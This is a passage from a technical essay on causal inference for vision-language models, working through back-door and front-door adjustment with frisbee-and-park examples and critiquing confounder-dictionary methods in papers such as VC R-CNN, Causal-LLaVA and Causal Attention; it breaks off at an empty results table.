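A model trained on the collection can learn to associate grass with frisbees just as it would from a real common cause. If the collection is used as a test set, the selection distorts the measurement. In this example, comparing pictures with the same context solves the problem, because Z lies on the open path X → S ← Z → I → A. The results then describe the curator's mixture of contexts, which may differ from the mixture outside the collection.

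Selection causes a worse problem when it depends on the model's own answers. Suppose someone removes the frisbee pictures to which CLIP gives a low score for "frisbee", keeps all the pictures without a frisbee, and then tests CLIP on what remains. The frisbee's effect on the score will look larger than it is. Comparing pictures with the same grass does not correct this, because the low-scoring frisbee pictures are missing from every group.

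### What stays constant in a frozen model

After training, a model's weights no longer change. Its answer is a function of the image, the prompt and the random numbers that it uses to sample words:

A = f(I, Q, ε).

(Earlier messages in a conversation count as part of Q.) A back-door path from the whole image to the answer would need a variable that affects the image and also reaches the answer by another route. The only other route is the prompt, assuming that the random numbers have nothing to do with the picture. Once we hold the prompt fixed, therefore,

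P(A | I = i, Q = q) = P(A | do(I = i), Q = q).

The model gives the same distribution of answers to an image whether a tourist photographed it or an experimenter made it pixel by pixel. Goyal and colleagues make a similar point about explanations of a single image, where the pixels determine the output and there is essentially no confounding.

The co-occurrences in the training data shaped f, but they are constant for any one model, so they cannot confound its answers. They become a variable if we compare several models. Suppose we train one classifier on a version of Waterbirds with a 95-to-5 pairing and another on a version with an even split, and test each on images from its own version. The pairing then affects both the test images and the weights, which creates the back-door path I ← pairing → weights → A. Testing both classifiers on the same images removes this path.

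Training also has a different outcome variable, the caption. A person who writes a caption has often seen the scene, so image ← scene → caption is a back-door path. Replacing the grass with sand in the image file would not change a caption that was already written. Training fits the correlation between images and captions, whatever produced it, so confounding in the data can lead to a function that relies on grass.

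This is why the arrow from co-occurrence bias to answer in Xu and colleagues' graph is wrong for a trained model. From this arrow and the one from the bias to the image, they infer a back-door path between image and answer. Their proposed remedy is to edit the image, and they define the average causal effect as

E[Y | do(X = X_cf), Q] − E[Y | X, Q],

where X is the whole image, X_cf the edited one and Y the model's answer. If the back-door path existed, this would be an odd comparison, since only the first term is interventional. In a frozen model the do-operator makes no difference, and the formula simply compares the answers to two sets of pictures. Their measurement can therefore survive without their graph. Replacing one object and asking about another tests whether the first affects the answer through the image, which is an ordinary causal path.

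### Confounding between concepts

The frisbee and the grass remain confounded even when the model is frozen, because they still come together in the photographs. Goyal and colleagues draw this distinction in their graph. Concepts such as cars and bicycles have arrows into the image, a dashed line shows that other concepts may confound them, and a thick arrow from image to output represents the classifier, whose workings are available for inspection. They define the causal effect of a concept X as

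E[f(I) | do(X = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(X = 0)].

The definition assumes that one can change a concept and leave the others alone, which might fail for concepts that exclude each other.

Goyal and colleagues tested the idea by training a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in pictures of a single coloured bar. In the biased training set, 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green. The researchers could change a bar's colour and nothing else, so they could compute colour's effect on the classifier's output exactly. With enough training data the effect was zero, because the classifier had learned to ignore colour. TCAV, a method that scores how important a concept is to a classifier's decisions, nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0. When colour and orientation were balanced in the data, the score was zero.

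The bars show that a strong correlation in the training data does not prove that a model relies on it, so each model needs its own test. Colour and orientation were about as easy to confuse as grass and frisbees, yet this classifier did not confuse them.

The same mistake can arise with individual inputs, such as patches of an image. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the features of a real object from the values that somebody plugs into an algorithm. The two normally agree, but an experimenter can plug in something else. The inputs cause the output whatever the causal relations among the real features, and so, for an input set T,

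E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)].

Here the expectation draws the remaining inputs from their usual joint distribution, without regard to x_T.

Their simplest example has two binary inputs that are always equal, each value having probability ½, and a function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ that never uses the second. Let x₁ be a frisbee patch and x₂ a grass patch. Shapley values give each input a share of the difference between the output and its average. An input's share is how much revealing it changes the expected output, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be revealed. For a picture with both patches, the output is 1 and the average is ½. If we compute expectations by conditioning, revealing the grass first raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because grass implies a frisbee. The grass comes first in one of the two orders, so it gets ¼, half the credit, whereas the interventional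 formula gives it zero because f doesn't use x₂.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that this approach ignores real dependencies between features. In the park scene, a real dog might prompt somebody to bring out a frisbee, and the model would then be more likely to say "frisbee" because the image contains one. Pasting a dog into the image doesn't add a frisbee. Both effects are worth knowing, but only the effect of pasting in the dog shows whether the model takes a dog as a sign of a frisbee.

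Both ways of computing the scores have problems. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), conditioning requires a further model of how the features relate, while intervening can produce inputs outside the distribution of the data. A frisbee patch in the middle of a motorway is an example of such an input. If the model gives a strange answer, the cause may be the motorway or the picture being unlike anything in the training data.

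### Can the prompt block a path between image tokens?

In *CausalPrune*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank visual tokens by their causal effect on the output, so that a generative model can discard the less important ones and run faster. They worry that a correlation-based method will keep tokens that show a beach when the question is about the colour of a car.

In their graph, a hidden image-level variable U affects all the visual tokens. This creates a back-door path from token Vᵢ to the output Y through any other token Vₖ:

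Vᵢ ← U → Vₖ → Y.

They include the hidden states between Vₖ and Y. In Lemma 2, they state that conditioning on the text tokens T blocks every such path. They first show that the text tokens are not descendants of Vᵢ, which is correct in their graph. They then argue that conditioning on the text blocks the path through U because the text is independent of U given the query.

That second step is wrong. The path has a fork at U and a chain at Vₖ, and T is not on it. To block it, we would have to condition on U or Vₖ. Conditioning on T cannot help because T is independent of U.

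Suppose, for example, that U is the result of a coin toss and V₁ = V₂ = U. The text T is a second, independent toss, and the output is Y = V₂ + T. Overwriting V₁ doesn't change Y, so the true effect of V₁ is 0. But among cases with the same text, Y is 1 higher when V₁ = 1 than when V₁ = 0, so adjusting for the text gives an effect of 1.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the visual tokens generally remain correlated after conditioning on the text. They reply that the tokens can be correlated as long as the paths are blocked, which is all the criterion requires. This is true in general, but here the other token affects the output, so the path is open.

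Holding the other visual tokens fixed would work in their graph. Janzing and colleagues use the same solution in an example where three inputs share a hidden common cause. They adjust for two of the inputs to find the effect of the third, so they don't need to observe the common cause.

The practical method adjusts each visual token's score by subtracting a term based on the covariance between visual and text tokens. In the graph used for the lemma, visual and text tokens are independent, so the covariance and the correction would both be zero. Elsewhere the paper assumes that they are correlated, because pictures of beaches tend to come with questions about outdoor activities. Even under that assumption, the correction concerns a different association from the one that runs through U.

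The uncorrected score is based on a gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in one token while the other tokens stay fixed. Zheng and colleagues say that the score is confounded because it comes from the observational distribution, but holding the other tokens fixed makes it an approximate intervention on a frozen model. Its main weakness is that removing a token is not a small change.

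The correction may still be a useful heuristic for choosing tokens. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with 128 visual tokens left, the full method averaged 63.2 across the benchmarks, compared with 62.5 without the correction. But a higher benchmark average is not evidence that the lemma holds or that the scores are free of confounding.

### Why adjustment does not make a model ignore context

Even a correct adjustment does not change the model. In the example with scores of 0.6 and 0.1, holding the grass fixed correctly showed that the frisbee had no effect, but the model still output "frisbee" for images of lawns.

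The difference is easy to lose when the adjustment is part of a training method. Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CouCE*, train image encoders for retrieval, where photographs of the same bird species should get similar embeddings. Their models do not process text, but the problem of backgrounds is the same. In their graph, the background affects the image and also a "spurious feature", which in turn affects the embedding. They therefore see a back-door path

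image ← background → spurious feature → embedding,

and propose to average over backgrounds to obtain the effect of the image.

But the encoder computes the spurious feature from the image. Given the image, the background behind the photographed subject has no further effect on the embedding, so averaging over backgrounds returns the same embedding. Water in the picture still affects that embedding through the pixels. According to an appendix to the paper, intervening on the image leaves a direct path from the background through the spurious feature to the embedding, and averaging neutralises that path. The graph also has an arrow from the image to the spurious feature, though, and averaging over a separate background variable does not remove the water from the image.

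Yuan and colleagues treat pose and lighting differently. They say that because pose and lighting directly cause the image, the encoder needs a separate constraint to make it insensitive to them. The same argument applies to the background, which also directly causes the image.

In practice they do add such a constraint during training. They keep a list of 2,048 feature vectors meant to represent backgrounds and use it to reconstruct a background component for each embedding. They then penalise the encoder when the component and the embedding point in similar or opposite directions. This changes the encoder, which averaging alone would not. A second penalty makes the encoder rank images consistently after random changes to their appearance.

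They tested the penalties on photographs of birds and cars. The scores are the percentage of pictures whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class:

| Training | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.14 | 90.06 |
| With background penalty | 72.32 | 91.47 |
| With appearance penalty | 71.96 | 91.65 |
| Full method | 73.23 | 92.73 |

The improvements are modest but appear on both datasets. It is less clear whether they come from ignoring the background. Yuan and colleagues identify background features by giving more weight to those that vary a lot within a class and little between classes. But a background that misleads a classifier typically varies between classes, as water does between waterbirds and landbirds. The rule would tend to give such a feature a low weight, so the penalty may miss the backgrounds that matter most. Retrieval accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot show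 whether the model ignores the background, because a familiar habitat may still help retrieval. A more direct test would put the same bird in front of a different background and measure how far its embedding moves.

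## How does adjustment work when the context can be listed?

If we know every context that matters and have recorded which one each picture shows, we can estimate the effect of a dog on a model's answer without altering the pictures. We compare pictures with and without a dog in parks, do the same for pictures taken elsewhere, and average the two differences. This method, called back-door adjustment, works for any list of contexts that meets the back-door criterion. Researchers who work on vision-language models rarely have such records, so they usually replace the list of contexts with a list of vectors, and much of the theory no longer applies.

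### The adjustment formula

Let X be the cause, Y the outcome and z a value of the context variable Z. The ordinary conditional probability is an average over contexts:

P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z | X).

Adjustment changes only the weights:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z).

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, derive the second formula from the altered graph, in which someone sets X and no arrow points into it. Write P′ for probabilities in that graph. Then P(Y | do(X)) is P′(Y | X) by definition, and

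P′(Y | X) = Σ_z P′(Y | X, z) P′(z | X)
= Σ_z P′(Y | X, z) P′(z)
= Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z).

The first line is the same average as before. The second follows because once someone sets X, its value no longer carries information about the context. The third line uses the original probabilities again, because setting X does not change how common each context is, and within one context Y responds to X in the same way whether someone set X or it occurred on its own.

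Suppose a model captions pictures that contain no frisbee, so any mention of one is an error. Parks appear in 40% of the pictures. Dogs appear in 60% of the park pictures and 10% of the others.

| Picture | Share of all pictures | Chance that the model mentions a frisbee |
|---|---|---|
| Dog in a park | 24% | 0.50 |
| Dog elsewhere | 6% | 0.10 |
| Park without a dog | 16% | 0.30 |
| Neither | 54% | 0.02 |

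Of the pictures with a dog, 80% show parks, so the model mentions a frisbee in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 of them. Of the pictures without a dog, about 23% show parks, and the overall rate of frisbee mentions is 0.084. The observed difference is 0.336.

For the adjusted difference we use the overall share of parks, 0.4, on both sides:

with a dog: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26
without a dog: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.132.

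The effect of the dog is therefore 0.128. The remaining 0.208 of the observed difference arises because pictures with dogs are more often pictures of parks.

The answer depends on the mixture of contexts. A dog adds 0.20 in parks and 0.08 elsewhere, which averages to 0.128 over this collection. The average would be 0.14 if half the pictures showed parks. To find how many mentions per picture would disappear if someone erased the dogs from the pictures that have them, we would use the share of parks among those pictures and get 0.176.

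### Contexts in which the target never appears

In their survey of trustworthy machine learning, Liu and colleagues also give the formula in another form:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y, X, z) / P(X | z).

In this form, a picture gets more weight if X is rare in its context. A dog picture from a park has a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and a dog picture from elsewhere has a weight of 10. If no building-site picture in the collection has a dog, P(X | z) is zero for building sites and we can't divide by it. The earlier form fails as well, because we have no picture from which to learn what the model writes about a dog on a building site.

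Adjustment requires *positivity*, which means that every value of X we want to compare must have some chance of occurring in every context. A very small chance satisfies the definition but still gives a poor estimate. In the Waterbirds training set, 74% of the pictures have a land background, but only 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds do. An adjusted estimate for waterbirds would get 74% of its weight from those 56 pictures.

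Long lists of contexts make this worse. MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that many of these papers use, has labels for 80 object classes. If the context is the full set of classes present in a scene, there are 2⁸⁰ possible contexts, and nearly all will be missing from any collection.

*High Dimensional Causal Inference with Variational Backdoor Adjustment* (2023) replaces the table of probabilities with learned densities, so the context can be a whole image. In one test, Z is a picture of a handwritten digit, X is a picture of the next digit, and Y is the two pictures side by side. After adjustment, pairs of non-consecutive digits became more probable, as they should when someone chooses X freely. But the training data contained no such pairs, so the network had to extrapolate. That is fairly easy when Y is just two pictures side by side, but it would be much harder to extrapolate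 how a captioning model responds to a kind of scene absent from its training data.

*Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023) rules out back-door adjustment for the pre-training data of large models because these data are often too large to access and divide into contexts.

### Object classes as a confounder dictionary

VC R-CNN, by Wang and colleagues, predates the current generative models, but later papers copied much of its design. It learns features for regions of a photograph. During training it takes two labelled objects from the same picture, such as a sink and a dining table, and predicts the class of the second, Y, from the features of the first, x. Wang and colleagues wanted it to learn what goes with a sink regardless of the room, whereas an ordinary network would learn from this task which objects tend to share a room.

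They had no record of the contexts, so they used a confounder dictionary with one vector for each object class, 80 in the case of MS-COCO. Each vector is the average of the features of all labelled objects in that class. The network computes a raw score for every possible answer,

f(x, z) = W₁x + W₂g(z),

where W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices and g(z) is a function of the dictionary vector. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total.

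The adjustment formula requires a separate softmax for each dictionary vector, followed by an average. To save computation, Wang and colleagues average the scores first and apply the softmax once:

E_z[softmax(f(x, z))] ≈ softmax(E_z[f(x, z)]).

The right-hand side is the *normalised weighted geometric mean* of the exponentiated scores. It raises each one to the power P(z), multiplies the results together, and rescales the products to add up to 1. Wang and colleagues also multiply each P(z) by an attention weight, which the network computes to measure how relevant the dictionary vector is to the current case.

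After training, they appended the learned features to the inputs of existing captioning and question-answering systems. CIDEr-D, in the table, measures how closely captions match human-written ones.

| Features added | CIDEr-D | Question-answering accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 126.0 | 67.1 |
| From training on object classes only | 128.0 | 67.2 |
| From predicting the second object without a dictionary | 128.6 | 67.4 |
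| With a dictionary of random vectors | 127.5 | 66.9 |
| With class averages weighted by P(z) alone | 128.9 | 67.2 |
| With class averages weighted by P(z) and attention | 131.6 | 67.7 |

The full method also reduced hallucination, lowering the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 12.6% to 8.8%. The share was 10.4% with features from ordinary prediction and 9.5% with features from object classes alone.

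These improvements are real, but they probably do not come from estimating a causal effect. The 80 classes are not alternative values of one context variable, because a bathroom can contain a sink, a bottle and a chair at once. Positivity also fails. Wang and colleagues note that people and toilets rarely appear together in photographs, for privacy reasons, and that adjustment raises the estimated probability of a person given a toilet. Their plots of this calculation omit every class that never appeared with a toilet, because those classes have no probability to average.

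The direction of the effect is also unclear. Wang and colleagues say that X may cause Y and that Y may cause X, and they want to learn both effects. An acyclic graph can have at most one of those arrows, so no single graph can include both effects.

### What the average inside the softmax computes

We can check the approximation by hand in the example of dogs and parks. With two possible outcomes, averaging raw scores means averaging log-odds. The approximate chance of a mention is then 0.211 with a dog and 0.065 without one, compared with the exact values of 0.26 and 0.132. The difference is 0.147 instead of 0.128. That error is tolerable for some purposes, although the probability without a dog is about half what it should be.

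If a model adds the scores for x and z, and the weights are P(z), the term W₂·E_z[g(z)] is the same for every picture. The bias term of an ordinary classifier already adds the same numbers to the scores every time, so this version of the adjustment changes almost nothing. The results are consistent with this, since VC R-CNN with weights of P(z) alone scored 128.9 and 67.2, close to the 128.6 and 67.4 for predicting the second object without a dictionary.

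Attention weights keep the term from being constant, but they vary from case to case, which the adjustment formula doesn't allow. Liu and colleagues describe such a weight as the probability that an image belongs to a given context. That probability is P(z | X), the factor that adjustment replaces. If attention gave parks a weight of 0.8 for every picture with a dog and 0.23 for every picture without one, we would get the unadjusted figures of 0.42 and 0.084 again. In VC R-CNN, the attention weights depend on the features of the second object, whose class the network is supposed to predict, so the network can get hints about the class from that object's own pixels.

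The order of the steps also matters. To adjust properly, we first estimate P(Y | X, z) from pictures whose context we know, and then average. Methods of this kind instead put the averaged dictionary into the network and train the whole network to match the observed labels, without ever giving it the context of each training picture. A flexible enough network trained this way learns P(Y | X), because that predicts the labels best. In the example, it would learn 0.42 for pictures with dogs, whatever vectors were in its dictionary.

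### Dictionaries in a generative model

*DeVLBert* (2020) extended the idea to language by using 1,600 object classes as visual confounders and 156 nouns as textual ones. *Causal-LLaVA* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added similar visual and textual confounder dictionaries to LLaVA.

Hu and colleagues first looked for co-occurrence in LLaVA's internal vectors. They averaged the vectors for each object class and plotted dining tables alongside the ten classes that most often appear with them. The classes were well separated in the image encoder's output but close together after the projector, the small network that maps image features into the language model's space. The researchers conclude that the projector learns the association from LLaVA's training data, much of which comes from MS-COCO.

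They therefore add a correction to the projector. If F stands for the image features and D for the visual dictionary, the new output is

g(F) + softmax(F(DW_k)ᵀ / √σ) DW_v W_o,

where g is the original projector, W_k, W_v and W_o are trained matrices, and σ is the length of the vectors. The softmax gives the attention weights, so the second term is a weighted mixture of dictionary vectors. A similar correction in the final layer of the language model uses both a visual and a textual dictionary. The vectors in the dictionaries are class averages that Hu and colleagues computed from 5,000 training examples, using an ordinary model early in its training.

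P(z) does not appear in this expression. Hu and colleagues say the adjustment formula uses a uniform P(z), which would weight every context equally, but the attention weights depend on the picture. They explain in an appendix that this keeps the average from "collapsing to a static vector". They are right about the collapse, but making the weights depend on the picture removes the independence between context and input that the formula was supposed to provide.

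The method was tested on three models. In the table, the caption column gives the percentage of captions that mention an absent object. The POPE columns give scores on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. In the random version, the absent objects are chosen at random, and in the adversarial version, they are objects that often appear with the ones in the picture.

| Model | Captions with an absent object | POPE, random | POPE, adversarial |
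|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 33.0 → 30.9 | 71.70 → 72.72 | 67.21 → 67.48 |
| LLaVA, 13B | 30.3 → 28.2 | 78.60 → 79.54 | 70.07 → 70.81 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 52.1 → 51.4 | 87.34 → 88.18 | 84.21 → 84.55 |

The scores improve everywhere, but in all three models they improve more on the random questions than on the adversarial ones, where a method that removes the effect of co-occurrence should help most. The largest gain Hu and colleagues report is on MME, a test of perception, where the 13B model's score rose from 711 to 872. Its baseline was no better than the 7B model's (714), so an unusually weak baseline may account for some of the gain.

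For the two older models, Hu and colleagues also doubled the batch size and halved the learning rate in the first stage of training to keep the larger projector stable. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the dictionaries and the training settings. LLaVA-1.5 kept the default settings, and its captions improved least.

In ablations on the older 7B model, correcting the projector alone reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 33.0% to 31.9%, while correcting the final layer alone reduced it to 32.7%. The choice of attention matrices mattered far more than which of these was corrected. In a separate comparison after pre-training, two choices cut the share of real objects that the captions mentioned from about 50% to under 18%. The causal graph does not distinguish these two choices from the ones that worked.

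### Correct answers as a dictionary

*Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (Zou, Jia and Bao, 2025) uses a dictionary of answers. In visual commonsense reasoning, a model sees a still from a film and chooses one of four answers to a question, then one of four justifications. Models can exploit words that the question and the right answer share. R2C, an older system, chose the right answer 36.9% of the time when the two shared words and 31.3% of the time when they didn't.

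Zou and colleagues made a harder test of 1,045 questions by removing questions that share words with their correct answers and limiting how often common answer words appear. In a second test of 1,687 questions, they balanced the answer words for each kind of object in the image.

In Zou and colleagues' graph, a variable for co-occurrence and word frequency affects both the model's combined image-text features and its answer. To represent this variable, they pick 1,000 correct answers from the training set at random, encode them as vectors, and add an attention-weighted average of them to the features. They also add a loss that pairs each question with an unrelated image, and present it as a penalty that makes the model focus on the right image. As printed, however, the loss falls when the model chooses the right answer despite having the wrong image, which would encourage it to ignore images.

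The percentages below are for MSGT, a stronger system. A question counts as correct only if both the answer and the justification are right.

| Version of MSGT | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| With dictionary | 16.4 | 16.8 |
| With unrelated images | 16.0 | 17.9 |
| With both | 18.4 | 19.2 |

The dictionary alone accounts for about seven more correct questions in the first test and three in the second. It did better on the first test when only the answer had to be right, raising accuracy from 37.7% to 41.2%. On the ordinary version of the task, the full method lowered the combined score from 53.3% to 52.2%. We might expect a small loss like this if the model relied less on cues that usually help, but also if the method simply made the model a little worse.

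A random selection of correct answers does not seem to be a list of contexts. A scene can be classified as a park or a street, but a film still cannot be classified as one of a thousand answers in the same way. The answers are also examples of the outcome, and adjustment requires variables that precede the outcome.

### Would random vectors work as well?

A new module also adds parameters and changes training, and either could raise a score. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues compare their dictionaries with random vectors or with a module of the same size that has no dictionary.

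The fullest published controls come from a related task, recognising a person's emotion from a photograph. *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition* (2023) addresses models that, for example, associate greenery with positive emotions. The method hides the person in each training picture, extracts features of the remaining scene, and groups them into 128 or 256 clusters. The cluster averages form the dictionary. The module's output is

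W_h h + W_g Σ_i λ_i z_i P(z_i),

where h is the original feature vector, the z_i are the cluster averages and the λ_i are attention weights. These are the results for one recogniser, EMOT-Net, on three datasets (mean average precision for EMOTIC and GroupWalk, accuracy for CAER-S):

| Version | EMOTIC | CAER-S | GroupWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 27.93 | 74.51 | 58.33 |
| Random vectors | 26.56 | 73.36 | 57.45 |
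| Scene clusters without attention weights | 30.05 | 75.21 | 59.83 |
| Scene clusters without P(z) | 30.63 | 75.59 | 59.94 |
| Full module | 30.88 | 75.82 | 60.74 |

The recogniser did worse with random vectors than with no module at all. Random vectors also did worse than ordinary training in VC R-CNN. *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (2024), an extended version of the work, reports that replacing the clusters with random vectors lowered the scores of two recognisers by 3.56 and 3.84 points on average. The contents of the dictionary therefore matter, at least in these systems.

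The other rows make a causal explanation less convincing. Removing P(z), the factor that defines adjustment, lowered performance by less than a point on each dataset. Without the attention weights, the sum in the module's formula is the same whether a picture shows a park or a hospital, yet this version kept more than half of the improvement on every dataset. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra trained layer, W_h. The test with random vectors doesn't rule this out, because with attention they add an irrelevant signal that changes from picture to picture and could hide any benefit from the layer. Testing W_h without any dictionary would be more informative.

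### Objects as proxies for context

Wang and colleagues admit that object classes do not cover every confounder, because their method does not observe colour, attributes and subtle features of the scene. They defend using object classes by arguing that objects are visible effects of a hidden context. For example, a toaster and a refrigerator suggest a kitchen, and a stop sign suggests traffic.

This is a reasonable defence of using objects, though adjusting for a proxy usually removes only part of the confounding. Suppose we cannot tell which pictures show parks but can see benches, which appear in 80% of park pictures and 10% of others, whether or not there is a dog. If we adjust for benches in the earlier example, the estimated effect of the dog is 0.259. The true effect is 0.128 and the unadjusted difference is 0.336, so adjusting for this fairly good proxy removes little more than a third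 of the bias. Adjusting for fountains and picnic tables as well would help further, provided they add information about which pictures show parks.

The back-door criterion rules out some objects as proxies, including a lead that is in the picture because of the dog and any collider, which X and Y both help to cause. Wang and colleagues tried to filter out colliders with a network trained to guess causal direction, but this barely changed their results (131.6 with the filter, 131.5 without).

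Another weakness of class averages, Liu and colleagues note, is that they do not separate a class's causal features from its other features. The average for frisbees, for example, may contain a good deal of grass.

A list of places avoids some of these problems. In the emotion experiments, features from a network trained to recognise scenes worked better than features from one trained to recognise objects (30.88 against 28.72 on EMOTIC). *Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning* (2024), which concerns systems that follow written directions through a building, uses room types. A question-answering model names the type of room in each view, and the image features are then averaged for each type. Unlike object classes, room types mostly exclude one another, so they are closer to the values of a single context variable.

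A list may also be the wrong method if it leaves out too much of the context. In *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020), a dictionary of 80 visual concepts improved a captioning model, but a version based on front-door adjustment, which does not require observing the confounder, did better.

*Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* replaces the fixed dictionary with a list of objects for each picture. An object detector estimates the probability that each class is present, and the method samples several possible sets of objects from these estimates. A fine-tuned language model uses each set, along with the picture and the text so far, to predict the next word. The method then combines these predictions with the original model's prediction. The network receives a definite z each time, so the method doesn't need to average dictionary vectors before the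 softmax.

The weights depend on the picture, which is appropriate because the question is how the text already written affects the next word about one particular picture. The detector does not use the text, so "a dog leaps across the park to catch a" cannot raise its estimate that a frisbee is present. But once the picture is fixed, there is no confounding between the earlier words and the next one for the adjustment to remove. Any benefit has to come from the detector's additional evidence about the picture, and a detector that has also learned to associate frisbees with grass could add the same error again.

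## What can be done when the context is not observed?

If nobody has recorded which pictures show parks, we cannot use back-door adjustment to compare pictures of parks only with each other. One alternative, *front-door adjustment*, measures the effect through a variable that carries it from cause to outcome. Another is to infer a stand-in for the missing context from correlations among several causes. Both rely on assumptions that are hard to satisfy when a network computes every variable from a single image.

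### Front-door adjustment

Suppose X affects Y through a mediator S, while a hidden context C affects both X and Y:

X → S → Y
X ← C → Y.

Pearl's front-door criterion has three requirements:

1. every directed path from X to Y goes through S;
2. there is no unblocked back-door path from X to S; and
3. X blocks every back-door path from S to Y.

We can then measure the effect of X on S and the effect of S on Y, and combine them. Nothing confounds X and S, so the correlation between them is causal:

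P(s | do(x)) = P(s | x).

S and Y are confounded by the path S ← X ← C → Y, but holding X fixed blocks it. We can therefore use back-door adjustment, with X in place of the context:

P(y | do(s)) = Σ_x′ P(y | s, x′) P(x′).

Since X affects Y only through S, the two steps combine into

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_s P(s | x) Σ_x′ P(y | s, x′) P(x′).

Here x is the value we set, and x′ ranges over all values of X in the population. The hidden context does not appear in the formula.

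For example, suppose a captioning system has two inputs, a yes-or-no report from a dog detector and a summary of the background. X records whether the picture shows a dog, S whether the detector reports one, and Y whether the caption mentions a frisbee. Half the pictures show a dog. The detector reports 80% of the dogs and also gives a false alarm in 20% of the pictures without one. These are the chances that the caption mentions a frisbee:

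| | Detector reports a dog | Detector reports no dog |
|---|---|---|
| Dog in the picture | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| No dog in the picture | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The observed rates are

with a dog: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84
without a dog: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26,

a difference of 0.58. For the front-door estimate, we start with the effect of the detector's report, averaging over pictures with and without dogs:

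report: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70
no report: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40.

Then we weight these by how often the detector reports a dog:

with a dog: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64
without a dog: 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.46.

The effect of the dog is 0.18, less than a third of the observed difference.

We can check this by making up the missing records. Suppose 90% of the dog pictures and 10% of the others show parks. Suppose also the chance of a frisbee mention is 0.15, plus 0.30 if the detector reports a dog, plus 0.50 if the picture shows a park. These numbers reproduce the table, and back-door adjustment for parks also gives 0.64 and 0.46.

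The method works here only because the detector makes mistakes. If S always equalled X, we would have no pictures in which the detector reported a dog that wasn't there, and we could not fill in the table. The method therefore requires positivity for the mediator, meaning that each value of S must sometimes occur with each value of X.

### Attention within and across samples

*Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds the formula into an attention layer. Such a layer compares a query vector with a set of key vectors, turns the similarities into weights, and returns a weighted average of a set of value vectors. Yang and colleagues worry that the layer learns misleading associations from the training data. If many training captions contain "person riding horse", the layer may link the person to the horse and lead the model to write "riding" even when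 the person is driving a carriage.

In their graph, X is the input, Y the output and S the information that the attention layer selects. The first part of their module, *in-sample attention*, is ordinary attention over the current picture or sentence, and its output stands for the sum over s. The second part, *cross-sample attention*, applies the same query-and-key operation to a dictionary of features from the whole training set, and its output stands for the sum over x′. They initialise the dictionary with K-means, which groups similar vectors into clusters. As in VC R-CNN, they average features before the softmax to save computation.

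They tested the module in two captioning systems, one built on an LSTM (an older kind of network for sequences) and one on a transformer:

| Captioning system | CIDEr-D | Captions with an absent object (%) | Correct gender words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 125.3 → 128.3 | 13.5 → 10.7 | 77 → 85 |
| Transformer | 128.5 → 131.7 | 12.1 → 9.7 | 82 → 92 |

The module also raised the question-answering accuracy of LXMERT, a pre-trained vision-language model, from 72.2% to 73.0%. These are good results for 2021, and the drop in mentions of absent objects suggests that the captions relied less on which objects usually appear together.

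However, the weights in the cross-sample part have the same fault as the attention weights in the dictionary methods, because they depend on the picture. Yang and colleagues compute the query from the current input, so their weights approximate the probability of x′ *given* that input instead of the P(x′) in the formula. In the dog example, if 80% of the attention weight went to pictures that match the current one in whether they contain a dog, the estimate would rise from 0.18 to 0.42. If all the weight went to matching pictures, the estimate would return to the unadjusted 0.58.

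The ablations do not show how much the causal reasoning contributed. With a randomly initialised dictionary instead of clusters from the training set, the transformer scored 129.8, so the new architecture provided 1.3 of the 3.2 points gained. Yang and colleagues did not test an extra attention layer of the same size without a cross-sample dictionary.

### Gradient steps in place of other samples

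Feeding the network features from another picture has a further weakness, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning*, point out: later layers can learn to ignore them. Li and colleagues work on image classifiers without text. They split the network into early layers h and later layers f, and use the early layers' output, S = h(x), as the mediator. That value is fixed once the image is known, so the sum over s has only one term:

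P(y | do(x)) = Σ_x′ P(y | h(x), x′) P(x′).

They then let x′ act on the network's parameters. If θ stands for the parameters of the later layers, they replace P(y | h(x), x′) with the output for x after one training step on x′. Averaging over all x′ gives approximately

P(y | do(x)) ≈ f_{θ − αg}(h(x)),

where g is the average gradient of the training loss and α the size of the step.

In practice, Li and colleagues divide the training images of each class into clusters and draw a batch from all of them. They compute g on this batch and take a provisional step. Then they measure the updated network's loss on a second batch and adjust the original parameters to reduce it. This procedure closely resembles MAML, an existing method that trains a network to perform well after a small update, and they offer their derivation as an explanation of why MAML works.

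They trained on several collections and tested on one that the network had not seen. The scores are average accuracies over the choice of unseen collection, all with the same augmentation of the training images:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | MAML | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
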